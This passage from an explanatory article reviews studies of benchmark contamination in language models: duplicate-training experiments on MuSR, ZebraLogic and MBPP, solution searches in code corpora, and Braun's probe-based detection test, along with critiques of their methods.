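They made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. For MuSR, they generated new stories from the logical outline behind each original mystery. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or swapped one category for another, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the exercises and wrote new Python solutions, which had to pass the original tests.

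For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on texts that had high cosine similarity to the test items but were not duplicates of them. They also tested most of the models on a control benchmark from a related field. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Training data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
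| MuSR | New stories, same outline | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| MuSR | Similar non-duplicates | 66.0 | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | 28.3 → 25.1 to 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Similar non-duplicates | 36.9 | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
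| MBPP | Reworded, new solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar non-duplicates | 46.4 | – | 48.8 | 55.3 → 53.1 |

(For similar non-duplicates, the score in the "unseen" column covers the whole benchmark.)

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both seen and unseen mysteries. It can't have memorised the answers to the unseen ones, so it must have learned something about how to solve this type of puzzle. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning improvement that carries over to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

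Some of the gain probably came from the worked solutions rather than the duplicated questions. Opus 4.5, which wrote the solutions, scores 91.6 percent on these mysteries. When the researchers instead used solutions from GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0 percent, the trained model reached only about 82 percent. Most natural duplicates don't come with step-by-step reasoning from a stronger model.

The other two benchmarks support the claim less well. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and combining all three kinds of change lowered the score to about 28 percent. On MBPP, the 7-point gain on unseen exercises is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and the untrained model's scores on the two halves already differed by 6 points.

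### What the similar non-duplicates show

Training on similar texts that were not duplicates raised scores by at most 2.6 points and lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14. The gains depended on whether a text contained the same problem or the same reasoning, and similarity to the test items alone was not enough to produce them.

A high cosine similarity is therefore a reason to inspect a training text, but it does not establish contamination. If a developer reports that 5 percent of a dataset exceeds some similarity threshold, that shows only that 5 percent of the dataset resembles the benchmark. Deleting those texts would not necessarily make the benchmark score more trustworthy.

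However, the MuSR comparison is limited evidence for this. No text in the training data had a cosine similarity above about 0.40 with any MuSR mystery, so the experiment could not test very similar texts that were not duplicates. MBPP provides a better test because the corpus contains many short programming exercises, but its scores are noisy. A more convincing experiment would compare duplicates and non-duplicates at the same cosine similarity, with solutions by the same model.

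### Training at a natural rate

A model trained only on duplicates is an unrealistic case. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated how common duplicates are in practice and mixed them into ordinary training data at that rate. For MBPP, about 40 percent of the sampled texts from the closest 0.1 percent were duplicates, which gives

0.4 × 0.001 = 4 in 10,000

for each test item. This is the rate assumed in the previous section's example of a detector with many false alarms.

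They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. They trained three models on this mixture and, separately, on an uncontaminated version. The table gives the contaminated model's advantage in percentage points after five and ten passes over the data.

| Model | Seen, 5 passes | Unseen, 5 passes | Seen, 10 passes | Unseen, 10 passes |
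|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +1.8 | −0.9 | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.1 | +5.2 | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.0 | +12.6 | +15.3 | +11.4 |

After ten passes, all three models had made statistically significant gains of 10 to 11 points on mysteries they had not seen. This is good evidence that a small share of duplicates can raise a score. But after five passes, Olmo 3 had gained almost nothing, and pretraining usually covers most texts only once or a few times. The estimate also differs between versions of the paper, and the one on Leech's website gives 13 to 19 points on unseen items.

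The rate is open to question. Spiesberger and colleagues measured it on MBPP but applied it to MuSR, whose natural rate in this corpus appears to be zero. It also seems high for MBPP. At 4 in 10,000 for each of 257 exercises, about 10 percent of all training texts would duplicate an MBPP exercise, unless many texts duplicate several. The sampling may explain this. The researchers report 128,408 labelled pairs, close to 100 per exercise from each of the five datasets. If they sampled the datasets equally, small datasets full of programming exercises counted as much as the enormous pretraining corpus. The rate may be realistic for fine-tuning data of that kind, but probably not for pretraining data as a whole.

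Exact copies had a different effect on Olmo 3 in this experiment. After ten passes, the model trained on copies scored 75.5 percent on the mysteries it had seen but 51.2 percent on the others, about the same as the uncontaminated model. The two Qwen models did improve on unseen mysteries after training on copies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports a result closer to Olmo's. It studied models of up to 344 million parameters, pretrained on web data with copies of the test set of MATH, a competition maths benchmark. Their gains came from memorisation rather than generalisation. Varied duplicates may therefore teach a model more than identical ones, but the two studies are hard to compare because their models differ in size.

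### Contamination or ordinary coverage?

The most serious objection is that, under a broad enough definition of contamination, a rate of 100 percent may show only that the training data covers the subject. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to remove the odd numbers from a list, and any large collection of code will contain programs that do this. Any benchmark of elementary tasks will have equivalents in the training data.

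Spiesberger and colleagues accept that many duplicates arise independently rather than from a leak, but argue that the origin doesn't matter for interpreting the score. People often cite reasoning benchmarks as evidence that a model can handle problems unlike those in its training data, and a score on familiar problems is weak evidence of that. The researchers also consider the view that developers should bring every common task into the training data. They argue that developers who do this should say that the scores measure performance on familiar tasks, and that it remains unclear whether such a model would cope equally well with new ones.

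The reply is convincing for claims about general reasoning, but less so for claims about usefulness. If MBPP is supposed to show whether a model can write the small functions that programmers need every day, familiarity with those functions is part of that ability. Spiesberger and colleagues caution that their results mean that benchmark gains are confounded, "not that they are illusory".

Their case that the generalisation is shallow depends on weak control benchmarks. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions that has little to do with logic grids. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, whose creators described it as undoable for GPT-3, so a small model could get better at solving mysteries and still fail it. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is the closest to its target, and scores on it rose by almost 12 points after training on reworded exercises.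 Leech's version of the paper suggests that the varied duplicates required some generalisation. That may be right, but then the best-matched control contradicts the claim that the generalisation is shallow.

### A narrower definition for code

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found much lower rates with a stricter definition. They searched two public collections of code, the GitHub part of the Pile and the Python part of the Stack, for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval.

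The search counted the single-character edits needed to turn each solution into every stretch of code of the same length, and used no embeddings. It then passed the 500 closest programs to a plagiarism detector, which compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names. A solution counted as seen if either method gave a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Solutions seen in the Pile (%) | Solutions seen in the Stack (%) |
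|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.6 | 20.8 |
| HumanEval | 12.2 | 18.9 |

For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues report 100 percent. The definition is probably the main reason for the gap, because a search for one reference solution misses every other correct program for the same task. The corpora also differ, which may explain part of it.

Even the strict method raised false alarms. It gave a perfect score to a function that counts the zero and negative values in a list, although the MBPP exercise was to count positive numbers. Short programs have few possible structures, so two of them can have the same structure and do opposite things.

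Riddell and colleagues also compared two models to separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2 percent of the MBPP exercises whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8 percent of the others. CodeGen-NL, whose training data contained very few of the same solutions, solved only 11.5 percent of the exercises in the first group, compared with 19.6 percent of all exercises. This suggests that the exercises familiar to StarCoderBase were, if anything, harder than average. The comparison avoids the artificial conditions of the fine-tuning experiments, though the two models also differ in other ways.

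Exposure to similar programs didn't guarantee success either. StarCoderBase failed one exercise whose solution is a function that returns *n* − 1, although the training data contained at least ten similar programs. The exercise was worded as finding the closest number smaller than *n*, and a model trained on the code may not produce it from that description.

### When the training data are closed

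All of these searches require the training data. A tester without access to it can reword the test items and check whether the score falls, but sensitivity to wording can look like contamination. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models sometimes answered the original question correctly and failed on a paraphrase, as one would expect from memorisation, but in many other cases they failed on the original and succeeded on the paraphrase.

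Another way to detect contamination is to examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. If a simple classifier, called a probe, can use these activations to distinguish benchmark items from comparable new items, the model may have seen the benchmark before. But a probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic, style and date. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, demonstrated this on WikiMIA, a popular test for such methods, where the familiar and unfamiliar texts come from different periods. A classifier with no access to the model separated them with 86 percent accuracy.

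Braun's method tries to subtract these nuisance differences. The probe reads only the question, since activations computed after the answer could reveal whether the model finds the item easy. Let *A_ℓ* be the probe's accuracy at layer *ℓ* in telling benchmark items from new ones. Let *B_ℓ* be its accuracy in telling apart two groups of new items, chosen to differ in surface features about as much as the original two sets do. The test statistic is

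*T* = Σ *w_ℓ* (*A_ℓ* − *B_ℓ*), with Σ *w_ℓ* = 0.

Because the weights *w_ℓ* add up to zero, a difference that is equally visible at every layer cancels out, and only a difference that changes with depth remains. Braun expects memory, unlike surface features, to produce this kind of difference. Shuffling the labels many times shows how large *T* would be by chance.

In four comparisons with well-matched texts from the Pile, the method found no sign of familiarity. Braun then tried models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with randomly chosen questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Because the choice was random, the remaining questions made an ideal comparison set. The last column includes the uncertainty in *B_ℓ*, whose value the original calculation had treated as known.

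| Copies in training | Text the probe read | *p*-value, *B_ℓ* treated as known | *p*-value, with its uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The one apparent detection disappeared after this correction. It was also for the model with fewer copies, although memorisation should be easier to detect in the model with more. A method that can't detect 50 exact copies is unlikely to detect a few paraphrases, but Braun did not test paraphrases and notes that a simple probe could miss other kinds of traces. The method also needs access to activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

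Braun recommends that benchmark creators keep a random share of the items private at release. Testers could later compare a model's scores on the public and private items, even if its training data and activations are closed. A gap would be good evidence that the model had memorised public items. But when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of the MuSR mysteries, it scored 87.9 percent on that half and 87.3 percent on the other. A comparison of public and private items from the same benchmark would therefore have shown almost no gap, although the training had raised both scores by more than 20 points.
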